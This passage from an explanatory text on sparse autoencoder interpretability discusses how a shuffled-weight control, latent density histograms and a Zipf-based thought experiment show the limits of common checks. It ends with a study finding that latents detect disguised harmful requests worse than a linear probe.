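A dictionary that reconstructs activations well but describes only the text is harder to detect. To study this case, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer language model, which preserved the overall distribution of the weights but destroyed the structure learned in training. They trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents responded to a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code,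 and the researchers couldn't find convincing interpretations for them.

The automated scores did not reveal the problem, since their median was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. The shuffled model had more latents that always fire on the same token, and these are trivial to explain. Two other tests did separate the models. In the first, people rated the real model's latents higher. The second checked whether the latents' effects on the output fitted their explanations. Claude judged whether specific tokens would plausibly follow when a latent fired, and its median accuracy was 74% for the real model and 50%, which is chance, for the shuffled one. The output is an informative check because the autoencoder is not trained on it.

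To see whether density could reveal such a dictionary, consider an invented one with a latent for each of the 4,096 most common tokens. Each latent's density equals its token's frequency. Suppose the language has 50,000 tokens and the $i$-th most common one has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, as in Zipf's law:

- The densities run from 8.8% down to 0.002%, or from −1.1 to −4.7 on the logarithmic axis.
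- About 98% of the latents lie between −5 and −3, which is the healthy range in Bloom's guide.
- Only eight fire on more than 1% of tokens, and none are dead.

An L0 of 0.78 would make this dictionary easy to spot, but the L0 is easy to raise. With a separate set of latents for the current token and for each of the 39 before it, the dictionary has 163,840 latents and an L0 of about 31, and the proportions in the histogram stay the same. The larger dictionary lists the last 40 tokens but shows nothing about what a language model does with them. The histogram's sharp left edge might look unusual next to the bell shapes that Gao and colleagues measured, but the dictionary would pass the common checks for dead and dense latents.

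### Density as a screen

Density is most useful for finding training failures, such as a large share of silent latents or a few dense latents that produce most of the firings. A researcher can find either without interpreting the latents. A researcher can also detect an unintended change in training by comparing the histogram with one from an earlier run on the same layer, with the same dictionary size, L0 and text.

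A latent's density indicates which further tests to run. A dense latent needs to be compared with position, parts of speech and the model's output, because examples alone are a poor guide to what it represents. A very rare latent needs more text, a second training run and a check of whether its encoder and decoder vectors point in similar directions. A latent of ordinary density still needs a sensitivity test before anyone treats its inactivity as evidence, for instance that a text contains no harmful request.

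Even then, a dictionary may not contain what a researcher needs. Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by methods absent from the training data. A linear classifier on the original activations was almost perfect. No single latent could fit even the training examples, and a combination of about 20 latents that did fit them was distinctly worse than the linear classifier on the new disguises. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of that gap.
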